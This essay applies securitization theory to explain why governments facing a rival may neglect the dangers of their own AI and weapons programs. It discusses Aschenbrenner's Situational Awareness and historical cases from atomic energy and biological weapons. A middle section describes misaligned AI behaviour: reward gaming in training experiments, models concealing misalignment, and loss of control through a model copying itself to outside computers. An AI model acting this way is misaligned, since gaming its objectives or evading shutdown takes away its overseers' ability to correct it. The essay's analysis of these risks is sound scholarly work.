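# Securitization and the neglect of self-inflicted risk in emergency framings

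## What securitization means and which risks it can hide

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Researchers in Copenhagen developed the concept in the 1990s, and scholars of international relations have since applied it to subjects including terrorism, migration and climate change. It may also help explain why a government that fears a rival's work on a dangerous technology might overlook the dangers of its own program.

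Securitization theory offers one possible reason why a government might study the dangers of its own program less closely than those of a rival's. Suppose two states are both developing a powerful weapon or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each has a home program, run by the state or its own companies, and faces a rival program, the other's competing project. A government usually knows far more about its home program, because it can question the engineers, read the test results and order more tests. An accident at home would also probably hurt the people the government is trying to protect. One would therefore expect officials to study the home dangers at least as closely as the foreign ones. The theory does not guarantee that officials will neglect the home dangers, and the rival's program may be as dangerous as the government believes.

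### The parts of a security claim

Security scholars traditionally defined security as a state's military capacity to defend itself. In the 1980s, others began to argue for a wider definition that included poverty, human rights or the environment. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Ole Wæver objected that these scholars still assumed that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. He proposed studying instead what people in authority do when they use the word "security".

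The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences change the world instead of describing it. For example, someone who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married by saying it. Philosophers call such utterances speech acts, and for Wæver "security" is one of them. A representative of the state who applies the word to some development thereby claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. The claim has force because a state that loses its sovereignty can no longer decide anything else, so survival has to come before every other matter. By this reasoning, it would also come before the safety of the state's own projects.

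Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed this idea into a general framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, sets out its parts. In an invented example that illustrates them, a prime minister tells parliament that a neighboring state will soon have AI systems able to cripple the country's defenses, and asks for a law that lets the national laboratory skip its usual safety review.

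The prime minister is the securitizing actor, the speaker who declares the threat. Such speakers usually hold political, military or economic power, which gives their claims authority. The country is the referent object, which the speaker says is threatened and needs protection. A referent object can also be an industry, a religious community or a local species, and in what scholars call macrosecuritization it can be as large as humanity. The threat is the neighbor's AI program. Parliament is the audience, the people who must accept the declaration for it to take effect. Skipping the safety review is the extraordinary measure, an action that normal rules would forbid or delay.

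In this case the extraordinary measure removes a check that might have found a fault in the home program. An emergency measure can add to the danger at home when the response to a threat is to build something dangerous faster. Many securitizations don't have this effect. A tariff or a closed border, for example, doesn't affect laboratory safety.

The framework also places issues on a scale. Some are of no concern to government. Others are political, meaning officials debate them and spend money on them under ordinary rules. Securitized issues are handled outside those rules. Issues can move in either direction, and Wæver mostly wanted them to move back into ordinary politics, a process he called desecuritization. His main historical example was détente, when West German politicians tried to reassure the communist regimes of Eastern Europe so that those regimes would have fewer excuses for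 treating contact with the West as a danger to their survival.

### When a claim succeeds, and what that proves

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call declaring something a security threat a "securitizing move". As Léonard and Kaunert summarize the theory, an issue becomes a security issue only after the audience has accepted the move. If a prime minister declares a threat and parliament dismisses the claim, the issue has not been securitized.

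Wæver put the matter more starkly in 1995, writing that something is a security problem once elites declare it to be one. But he allowed that the declaration could fail, and he read the 1989 collapse of the Eastern European regimes as such a failure. In earlier crises, a new leader had called for order and the ruling circle had complied, but in 1989 nobody in that circle wanted to make the call. The regimes had long lacked legitimacy with their publics, so the audience that mattered was the elite itself.

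The theory remains weak on who counts as the audience. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* repeats a complaint by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka that researchers will struggle to judge between rival explanations while the audience is unspecified. Rita Floyd would drop the need for an approving audience. In her account, a securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, a relevant agent then changes behavior, and the securitizing actor defends the change by pointing to that threat.

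The disagreement affects how historians study secret programs. A weapons or AI project may go ahead with the approval of a dozen officials and no public debate. The Copenhagen definition requires a historian to work out whether those officials were the audience and what persuaded them. Under Floyd's, it is enough that the action followed the claim and that the leader justified it in those terms. Her definition is easier to apply when there are few records, but the older one usefully directs attention to the people who could have refused. In government, that can be a group as small as a cabinet or a budget committee.

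Neither definition requires the threat to be real. Critical Legal Thinking contrasts terrorism with traffic accidents, which kill many more people every year. Societies accept traffic accidents as a fact of life, while governments since September 2001 have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and wars. The contrast is good evidence that death tolls do not determine which issues reach the top of the scale. Terrorism could still be a serious danger, since its death toll might have been higher without some of those measures. An audience can also reject a warning that turns out to be correct.

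A historian who shows that a leader securitized a rival's program still needs separate evidence about the rival to show that the leader exaggerated the threat. Some mainstream scholars complain that the Copenhagen School does not take threats to national security seriously enough, and the complaint is fair against anyone who uses the theory to debunk threats without examining them. Critics on the opposite side argue that the climate crisis is so dire that governments ought to securitize it. Both groups could be right, and it would still be an open question whether a government's own programs are dangerous, because a real enemy abroad does not make a faulty system at home any safer.

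### Dangers that come from the home program

Self-inflicted risk is the chance that a state's own program will seriously harm that state or the world without any enemy action. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, gives an example from ordinary military technology. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries deployed to stop enemy missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members.

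The words "without any enemy action" exclude from the definition any harm that depends on an enemy's decision, such as a rival stealing an AI system and turning it on its makers, or planting a hidden flaw in it. They also exclude the security dilemma, in which one state arms for defense, its neighbors cannot tell defense from attack and arm as well, and everyone ends up less safe. The home program contributes to that danger, but the rival still has to act before the harm occurs.

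The central self-inflicted danger of advanced AI is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues objectives other than those its developers or operators intended. Misalignment can arise from how engineers make these systems. They train a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on as many as trillions of adjustable numbers, rather than writing out rules for the system to follow. Part of that training rewards outputs that score well on some measure, and a system can score well for the wrong reason.

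CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers tried to train a robotic arm to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts through a camera. The arm learned to position itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. It did what its training had rewarded, so it had not broken down in the ordinary sense, and nobody had sabotaged it.

This is why CNAS treats misalignment as a different problem from unreliability. More capability tends to help an unreliable system, but it may make a misaligned one worse because the extra skill serves the wrong objective. For example, a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will get better at finding them. Tests can also miss misalignment. In another experiment, the developers trained a software agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the far right, so going right and getting the coin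 produced identical scores. The agent reached the coin every time, but when testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge.

An engineer who finds such a fault in a laboratory can switch the system off and train it again. Under loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. According to CNAS, one way this could happen is for a model to copy itself to outside computers and run there independently, where its operators would lose most of their usual means of changing it or shutting it down. Definitions of loss of control vary, and so do estimates of its likelihood. In a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes it as a hypothesized risk in which regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines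 AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the report links such scenarios to systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, among other abilities. A misaligned system can also do serious damage without loss of control, but operators who can still switch it off have some chance of limiting the damage.

### Threats and hazards

Everyday English uses "threat" for almost anything dangerous, and official American usage can be nearly as broad. FEMA, the US disaster agency, defines a threat as any natural or man-made occurrence, individual, entity or action with the potential to do harm. It took the definition from the *Risk Lexicon* of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010). But in the lexicon's entry for "adversary", DHS uses "threat" more narrowly, for something with both the intent and the capability to do harm.

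The narrow sense of "threat" is better for studying security claims. In this sense, a threat comes from someone who intends harm, and a hazard does not. DHS uses the term "accidental hazard" for a source of harm created by negligence, error or unintended failure, such as a chemical storage tank in a loading area without a concrete barrier. A terrorist might change plans when the owner puts up a fence, but a hazard like this cannot be deterred and does not adapt to defenses.

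Wæver relied on the same difference when he questioned whether environmental damage should be treated as a security issue. Security as states have practiced it concerns contests of will, in which one side tries to impose itself and the other resists. Environmental harms fall outside such contests because they are generally unintentional, though he granted that this makes them no less serious. Accidents in a home program also fall outside them, because the engineers do not intend them.

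Both deliberate threats and unintended hazards can arise at home or abroad. A domestic program can have a saboteur on its staff, and a rival's laboratory can have an accident. A misaligned system that a rival built could also do worldwide harm that the rival never wanted.

Misaligned AI is a hazard by origin, because the model's objective comes out of training and no person or state chose it with harm in mind. It fits the category slightly awkwardly, though, because defending against it would feel to operators much like facing an enemy, and calls for some of the methods of counterintelligence. CNAS warns that advanced models may be able to conceal their misalignment, and recommends exercises in which a red team, a group that plays the attacker, looks for ways a misaligned model could do harm undetected.

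The DHS definition of strategic risk covers risks from external threats and also risks that arise from "flawed or poorly implemented strategy". Officials therefore already have a term that includes self-inflicted risk, so if assessments leave it out, the reason is not a lack of vocabulary.

### Omitted, discounted or accepted

Whether a government neglected a risk depends on how officials treated it in their assessment. Showing that the government ran the risk isn't enough, because every large program carries some. Officials can treat a risk in three ways. A homeowner worried about burglars, for example, might draw up a list of dangers to the house, which has an old gas boiler in the basement.

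If the homeowner's list covers the locks and the back window but not the boiler, the homeowner has omitted the risk. If the list says "boiler: probably fine" but nobody has inspected the boiler, the homeowner has discounted the risk. Both are forms of neglect. Now suppose an engineer inspects the boiler and estimates the chance of a leak. If the homeowner weighs this against the price of a new boiler, buys a carbon monoxide detector and keeps the old one until spring, the homeowner has accepted the risk. That isn't neglect, even if the boiler leaks in February. The neighborhood may have real burglars in all three cases.

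This use of "accepted" is stricter than the official DHS definition, which counts any explicit or implicit decision not to act on a risk as acceptance. Under that definition, almost any silence about a risk could be read as a decision to accept it. The stricter use requires an analysis, though not necessarily a quantitative one. The example in the DHS glossary would qualify, because the organization accepts the risk after working out that protective measures would cost more than the expected consequences.

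In practice, discounting a risk is hard to distinguish from accepting it, because both can produce the same statement. When an official writes that one risk outweighs another, as the Department of War (2026) did when it ranked the risk of slowness above that of "imperfect alignment", the judgment may follow a long analysis or none at all. Only the analysis itself, or good evidence that nobody made one, can settle the matter. Secrecy makes this harder, because a classified study may have examined a risk that a public document does not mention. The omission is some evidence that nobody considered the risk, but it is far from proof.

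Accepting a risk can also be a bad decision, either because the analysis is poor or because the people who accept the risk are not the ones who would suffer from it, as when a landlord keeps the old boiler in a tenant's basement. These are serious objections, but they concern the quality and fairness of a choice that somebody did make.

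## How naming an enemy leaves no place for one's own hazards

When speakers claim that a rival threatens the nation, they give officials little reason to raise the risks of their own country's program, and officials cannot weigh risks that nobody has raised. This neglect results from how speakers build the claim, and it can happen even when everything they say about the rival is true.

### The steps of the claim

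The prime minister who wants the national laboratory to skip its safety review is making an argument with roughly five steps:

1. The country must survive.
2. The neighbor's AI program will soon be able to destroy it.
3. The usual rules are too slow to prevent this.
4. If the laboratory skips its review, the country will have its own system in time to protect itself.
5. Parliament should therefore let the laboratory skip the review.

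In their survey *'Securitization' revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka call the threatening thing the "referent subject", to pair it with the referent object. The neighbor's program is the referent subject in step 2. The home program first appears in step 4, as the remedy. People usually ask whether a remedy will work, when it will be ready and what it will cost. A member of parliament could also ask whether the home program might destroy the country by itself, but none of the five steps prompts that question.

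The argument also has a gap, because step 5 follows only if skipping the review makes the country more likely to survive overall, and the prime minister has said nothing about that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that with the review there is a 10% chance that the neighbor destroys the country and a 1% chance that the home program does. Skipping the review cuts the first figure to 4%. If it also raises the second to 3%, the chance of escaping both dangers rises from about 89% to 93%, and the prime minister is right. If it raises the second to 9%, the chance falls to about 87%. The neighbor is equally dangerous in both cases, so the right decision depends on how much skipping the review increases the danger from the home program, which the prime minister's claim omits.

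A careful speaker could give the number, or at least say that engineers have studied it. But a leader who wants quick approval has a reason not to, since admitting any hazard in the home program gives the audience grounds to refuse.

A speaker could instead name advanced AI itself as the threat and humanity as the referent object. Both countries' programs would then belong in step 2. This is a form of macrosecuritization, and the scholar Nathan Sears has argued that such claims often lose to national ones.

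### From comparing risks to ranking them

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, describe security language as magnifying a problem and presenting it as the top priority. The justification for that priority is Wæver's point that survival has to come first.

Putting survival first is sound for most purposes. A government facing invasion is right to put off pension reform, and it may even be right to tolerate some deadly accidents. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were a hazard to friendly aircraft, but a country under missile attack would probably still want them. The reasoning fails when the government's own program could also destroy the country, because putting survival first doesn't determine which of the two dangers to reduce.

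The speaker has named only the rival as a danger to survival, so it is easy to move from "survival comes before other goods" to "the rival comes before other dangers" without noticing. The second statement ranks dangers, and someone who follows it strictly deals with the rival before considering any other danger, however large. In the invented example, a parliament that followed this ranking strictly would skip the review in both versions, because skipping it reduces the danger from the neighbor. It would also reject a one-week test that halved the danger at home if the delay added even a tenth of a percentage point to the danger from abroad.

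Few officials would go that far. They seem more likely to put off examining the home program until the emergency has eased. If the rivalry lasts for decades, the effect could be much the same.

### Looking for conditions that could cause harm

Governments can treat something as a security matter without reasoning this way. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Olaf Corry responded to writers who thought that risk had become the new security, with states making exceptional measures permanent to deal with hypothetical dangers. Corry distinguished threat-based reasoning, which is about the direct causes of harm, from risk-based reasoning, which is about the conditions that make harm possible. He called the risk-based kind riskification and described it as "second-order" security.

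Climate change planning in a city on a river shows the difference between threat-based and risk-based reasoning. The planners can raise the flood walls and stop people from building on low ground, but they have nobody to deter and cannot stop the rain. Morsut and Engen (2023) explain in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* that threat-based reasoning assumes a clearly defined source of danger and a time frame. Risk-based reasoning deals with harm that could come from many sources at some uncertain time, and it doesn't need a hostile outsider. It leads to permanent programs that make the protected thing less vulnerable, and it favors precaution, meaning that officials act before they know whether the harm will occur.

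Morsut and Engen give the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of risk-based measures, and say the public saw them as legitimate because the authorities explained them openly. But confining people to their homes looks very much like an extraordinary measure, however well a government explains it, so the line between the two kinds of reasoning is less sharp in practice than in theory.

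Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, therefore place risk-based reasoning, in varying degrees, between normal policymaking and full securitization. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, looked for both kinds of securitization in the climate policies of Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted the resulting three-way comparison for their study of AI:

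| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the issue | Direct harm that endangers the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm to something officials can govern | Something officials can measure, adjust and manage |
| What the plan is for | Defending against an outside threat | Improving governance and building resilience | Getting the most benefit by trading one good against another |
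| What the description justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action, in the name of survival | Precautions, including safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |

Only the threat column specifies that the danger comes from outside. An official who worked from the risk column would ask what conditions could let an AI system do the country serious harm. Some would involve the neighbor, but others would involve the national laboratory, such as engineers being unable to detect that a system had learned the wrong objective, or operators being unable to switch it off. Skipping the safety review would also be one of these conditions. Because the question doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, it covers misalignment at home as well as an attack from abroad.

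In normal politics, officials could also examine their country's own program, weighing the cost of a review against its benefits as they would for a bridge or a hospital. But they might then treat a small chance of catastrophe as just another drawback that enough benefits could outweigh.

Risk-based reasoning also has drawbacks, as Corry acknowledged. Barquet and colleagues studied how Dordrecht in the Netherlands, Halmstad in Sweden, and Stavanger and Bergen in Norway were adapting to floods and other effects of climate change. They found that treating the problem as a risk made it a technical matter for specialists, with little urgency and little attention to its wider social implications. An AI safety office could likewise produce careful assessments that nobody with power reads.

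Officials who take a risk-based approach may still look for enemies. In *Riskification and the production of threat*, Aanonsen and Knudsen compare EINSTEIN, a US government system for detecting computer intrusions, with parts of Prevent, a British counter-terrorism program. They describe how calculating and profiling risk can itself lead the authorities to treat certain people as dangerous.

Precaution may also be too slow against a real opponent, who can change plans in response to it. But a government doesn't have to use one approach for everything. It could treat the neighbor's program as a threat and its own laboratory as a risk, as long as its assessment of the program doesn't decide in advance how it assesses the laboratory.

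### The case of *Situational Awareness*

The five steps are easier to judge when applied to a real text. *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, is about the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It makes an unusually full case for treating AI as a matter of national security.

One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, follows the steps closely. The referent object is the free world, whose survival Aschenbrenner believes is at stake. The threat is a Chinese Communist Party armed with superintelligence, which could use it to conquer other countries and make its own rule permanent. The remedy is an American lead. Aschenbrenner makes the claim to priority explicitly, writing that "the United States must win" and that "we risk it all" if America and its allies lose the race.

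Aschenbrenner argues from the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because AI systems would compress decades of military research into a few years. He also thinks China could catch up by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He may be wrong on any of these points, but the form of his claim is not evidence that he is.

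Critics who have read Aschenbrenner's essay through securitization theory object that he presents China as the thing to fear, when he could have presented superintelligence itself that way. They count 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of the 7 uses of "existential", they find that 3 describe the race with China and only 1 clearly describes the danger of AI to humanity.

The original partly supports this. In the rivalry chapter, Aschenbrenner presents the United States and its allies as what needs protecting and China as the main threat. Even when he writes there of the "greatest existential risk" from AI, he is referring to new means of mass death, which people would have to build and use. That makes it a threat in the narrow sense, whereas misalignment is a hazard.

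But Aschenbrenner does discuss the home program's dangers, and the counts miss most of this discussion because he uses other names, such as "superalignment", his term for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The essay's chapter on superalignment runs to 21 pages, against 15 for the chapter on the rivalry. In its summary, he calls reliable control an unsolved but solvable technical problem and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic". The word "safety" also appears at least ten times in the rivalry chapter. Of the three ways to treat a risk, he comes closest to accepting it, since he discusses the danger at length and argues for going ahead anyway.

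### Whether a lead buys safety

He argues for going ahead because a lead makes the home program safer. He expects that developers may need to pause for about six months in the middle of the most dangerous period, or move much of their computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, and he predicts that it would race on without any caution. He therefore sees a large lead as something to "cash in" for safety. He dismisses the main alternative, an international treaty, as fanciful because each side would be too tempted to break out of it.

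This reply is serious because, if Aschenbrenner is right about how a close race would go, even someone who cares only about misalignment should want one side to be well ahead. It also supplies what the five-step argument lacks, an account of how the remedy affects the danger at home. Some ways of gaining a lead add nothing to that danger. Better security at American laboratories, which he considers urgent, would slow China down without requiring anyone at home to skip a safety test.

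Unlike other ways of gaining a lead, cutting safety work creates a backlog that the laboratory must use its lead to clear. Aschenbrenner could answer that six months studying the dangerous system itself would teach engineers more than six months on its weaker predecessors. That is plausible, but it makes the whole plan depend on the pause happening.

The pause is also the weakest part of the plan politically. After telling the public and the legislature for years that every month counts, leaders would have to persuade them to give up six months just when the goal was closest. The rivalry chapter's suggestion that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive makes this harder. A president with a two-year lead could reason that 18 months is still plenty, but one who was unsure of the lead's size, or who had come to believe that every month counts, might not dare to pause. Aschenbrenner's critics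 make a similar point, that a government would have to stop treating AI as a national emergency before it could use up any of the lead it had gained by doing so.

The essay therefore does include the home program's dangers in its security claim, but it oddly treats them as another reason to get ahead. They become a reason to slow down only later, if somebody decides to stop.

### If words explain less than the theory holds

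All of this concerns what speakers say, and many scholars think the Copenhagen School relied too heavily on speech. According to *'Securitization' revisited*, McDonald complained that the school had barely explained how to tell when securitization has happened. He also thought it tried to maintain both that saying "security" produces its effect and that the effect depends on the audience. Balzacq argued that context has an influence of its own. It affects how an audience receives a claim and determines who is in a position to make one.

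The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows why the audience matters. In a study by Roe that the survey describes, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough for him to go ahead. Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. A leader who doesn't mention faults in the home program to voters may still hear about them constantly from its engineers. A speech alone therefore doesn't show that a government has overlooked a hazard.

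Audiences can also reject the claim that a threat exists. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, gives the example of American efforts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Whether these efforts succeed depends partly on European firms, some of which have had good experiences with the technology.

Scholars who study security practices argue that governments can securitize an issue with hardly any speeches. According to Basaran, ordinary laws created airport waiting zones, which many people would regard as exceptional places. A national laboratory could likewise lose its safety review through a budget cut or a change to a procurement form. If that happened, the wording of security claims would explain none of the neglect.

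Existing institutions can also weaken or block a security claim. Barquet and colleagues report that Rhinard and colleagues name three obstacles: the division of responsibility among ministries and levels of government, a society's memory of past dangers, and the interests of groups already active in the field. A country that remembers a reactor accident might keep inspecting its own AI laboratory even if its leaders repeatedly warn about a neighboring country.

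Some security claims widen debate. *Transformative securitization* examines how Denmark and Norway responded to COVID-19, climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Some responses strengthened the executive and narrowed discussion, while others, especially on climate, drew more people into it. Climate change may differ because it has no enemy behind it and the countries warning about it also contribute to it.

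If these critics are right, as they probably largely are, naming an enemy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to neglect the hazards of its own program. *Situational Awareness* is a counterexample to any strong version of the argument, since it names an enemy and still devotes a chapter to its own side's hazards. A weaker version survives, which is that naming an enemy doesn't prompt anyone to ask about the dangers of the remedy, so the question has to come from somewhere else, such as a law, a regulator or a worried engineer. Where a government has such a source, naming an enemy may do little harm.

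The weaker version is still testable, because it predicts that an institution's documents about AI as a rival's weapon will discuss hazards at home less than its documents about AI as a risk to manage. If both discuss them equally, or if governments neglect the hazards of their own programs just as often when they have no rival, the structure of the claim explains very little. Researchers would also need to study claims that audiences rejected, since *'Securitization' revisited* points out that the literature consists largely of successful cases. In those cases, anyone who might have asked about the home program has already accepted the claim.

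## National survival against human survival in the historical record

Scientists and politicians have sometimes presented nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change as threats to all of humanity, without naming an enemy. Governments have often done much less than these advocates urged. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that this happens when great powers treat a shared danger as a contest for national survival. If he was right, rivalry tends to defeat the security claims most likely to draw attention to the risks of a country's own programs.

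### Claims on behalf of something larger than a state

Buzan and Wæver (2009) argued in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* that securitization theory had concentrated on states and similar groups that treat one another as friends or enemies. They added the concept of macrosecuritization to cover security claims made on behalf of something larger than these groups. Such claims can absorb many smaller ones. During the Cold War, for example, governments fitted local conflicts into the struggle between communism and capitalism.

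Buzan and Wæver proposed four cases: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the American-led war on terror. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (Vuori 2024) sets out the four kinds of universal claim Buzan and Wæver found in such cases. Some speakers defend an ideology they think would be best for everyone, such as Marxism. Some claim superior rights for one group, as the Nazis did. Some defend international institutions such as state sovereignty, and others warn of physical destruction that could reach all of humanity.

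Only a warning of physical destruction can easily be made without naming an enemy. Aschenbrenner's claim is a macrosecuritization because his "free world" is larger than the United States, but he still names China as the threat. A speaker who wants listeners to examine their own country's program therefore has to change what counts as the threat, because enlarging the referent object isn't enough.

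Claims on behalf of humanity also have a difficult audience. Most countries have laws that give officials extra powers in a national emergency, but Vuori points out that an international declaration of a climate emergency does little more than recognize the threat and stress its seriousness. No world government exists to take extraordinary measures, so the speaker has to persuade the states that could, and the most powerful of these are often rivals.

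### Sears's theory and his ten cases

Sears (2020) warned in *Existential Security* that treating a danger to humanity as a matter of national security could make the danger worse. He developed the argument in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto. He defended it in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died the following March.

Sears's dissertation examines why great powers have taken extraordinary action against some dangers to humanity and not others. Sears argues that leaders can see each danger in two competing ways. In one, humanity is the referent object, and states must restrain themselves together. In the other, the nation is the referent object, and it must keep up with its rivals. When the national view prevails, leaders fear the other side more than the shared danger, and they don't act together against it.

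Sears named three conditions that affect which account wins:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is
- how much influence the domestic groups promoting each account have, and what their interests are
- what political leaders believe about the threat

He counted a case as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to authority had presented an issue as a threat to humanity's survival and proposed extraordinary action to escape it, but states had not responded strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger. Four of the ten cases count as at least partial successes: the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. The six failures are the international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, the later campaign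 to declare a climate emergency, the loss of biodiversity, and AI.

Sears studied three of the ten cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014, a case still unfolding when he wrote.

### Atomic energy in 1946

Some of the scientists who built the American atomic bomb were among the first to warn that it endangered everyone. In March 1946 the US government published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run the plants able to make bomb material. On June 14 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes his speech, in which he told the other delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead".

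Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working, and no state could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first agree to ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and work out the controls separately. In July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

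All three of Sears's conditions favored the national account. The distribution of power was unstable because the American monopoly would end at some unknown date. In Washington, scientists who wanted international control lost influence to officials who saw the bomb as a national asset. Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to the author's Effective Altruism Forum summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 article that builds on Sears.

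But the two governments could have failed to agree even if both had put humanity first. Each plan made the other side take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviets to open their mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own. A leader who believed that the bomb threatened everyone could still have refused to go first, especially with a rival as secretive as Stalin. On this reading, the talks failed because there was no safe sequence of steps, and better inspection might have helped more than a different way of talking about the danger.

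The case is also weak evidence that rivalry makes governments overlook the dangers of their own programs. American officials had studied the danger and published a detailed plan to deal with it, so they were much closer to accepting the risk than to overlooking it. They were mainly concerned with atomic war, which requires an enemy to act, so most of the risk was not self-inflicted.

### Biological weapons from 1969 to 1972

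On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. He appealed to the interests of humanity, warning that such weapons could cause global epidemics and harm future generations. But his government also had reasons that concerned only the United States.

Biological weapons were hard to use in battle. An infection takes days to disable anyone, and wind can carry germs to the wrong people, including the attacker's own troops. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also fairly cheap, so if they had become normal, poorer countries would have gained a means of mass killing that only a few rich countries otherwise had. American restraint could help discourage that.

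Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree to do the same. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but includes no system of inspections.

Sears counts this case as a success, which is open to challenge. Haydn Belfield (2023), in the tribute *Nathan Sears*, points out that the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history, the only one whose destructive capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons. If the aim was to protect humanity from these weapons, the treaty failed for about two decades in one of the two countries that mattered most. It did better by other measures, since the American program ended and the ban gave other governments a rule to cite against anyone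 caught breaking it.

The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer example of the neglect of domestic hazards than the atomic talks are. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the program who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and thought the Americans had hidden their work. Their belief in a rival program helped justify work that endangered people at home. The case does not show that Soviet officials failed to analyze the risk of a leak, since they may have known about it and carried on.

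### When national interest helps

The American decision of 1969 suggests a fairly simple test of whether national and human security require the same policy: would a country be better off stopping a weapons program even if its rival cheated? American officials could plausibly answer yes for biological weapons. The weapons added little to the country's strength, the nuclear arsenal would still deter a Soviet attack, and stopping removed some danger at home. In 1946, neither the American nor the Soviet government thought the same of atomic bombs. Each believed that it could lose a war, or its independence, if it stopped and the other did not.

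A country that fails this test may still cooperate if it can detect cheating early enough to respond. Belfield cites the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles, as an excellent example of great-power agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit these defenses, partly because each expected the other to answer a strong defense by building more missiles to overwhelm it. Satellites let each side count the other's launch sites. Both governments could justify the treaty on national security grounds, without putting humanity first.

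This is hard to reconcile with the view that a national framing always leads to failure. Lewis-Jones goes further and argues that efforts to secure humanity will succeed only if states come to see humanity's security as part of their national interest. He finds it puzzling that they have not done so with nuclear weapons, since a large nuclear war would destroy the states that the weapons are supposed to protect. He cites a set of war games about a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

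Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear weapons have become part of how the nuclear powers see themselves, so disarming would threaten a state's identity even if it made the state safer. That may be true of some governments, but a simpler possible explanation is that a state can agree everyone would be safer without nuclear weapons and still fear being the only one without them.

Advanced AI shares features with both biological and nuclear weapons. Like an escaped germ, a misaligned system could hurt its owner first, and a government that believed this was likely would have a selfish reason to hold back whatever its rival did. But AI could provide far more military and economic power than anthrax, so stopping alone looks as risky as it did with the bomb. A leader who thinks the country's own program is safe will see only the disadvantages of restraint, so in the present talks between the United States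 and China on AI, each government's view of misalignment may matter as much as its view of the other government.

### How far the cases support the theory

Sears counts a case as a macrosecuritization failure only if states did too little about the danger, so it is true by definition that such a failure leaves humanity exposed. His claim that a national framing causes the failure does need evidence, and the argument for it can also be circular. If the main sign that leaders thought in national terms is that they built the weapon, then every weapon will seem to confirm the theory. To avoid this, researchers would have to use documents written before anyone knew the outcome to work out how leaders saw the danger.

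The definition also leaves no obvious place for a government that reduces a shared danger for selfish reasons. Suppose Nixon had never mentioned epidemics and had only called biological weapons a waste of money. The United States would still have destroyed its stocks, and humanity would have been just as much safer, even though nobody had persuaded the great powers to act on its behalf.

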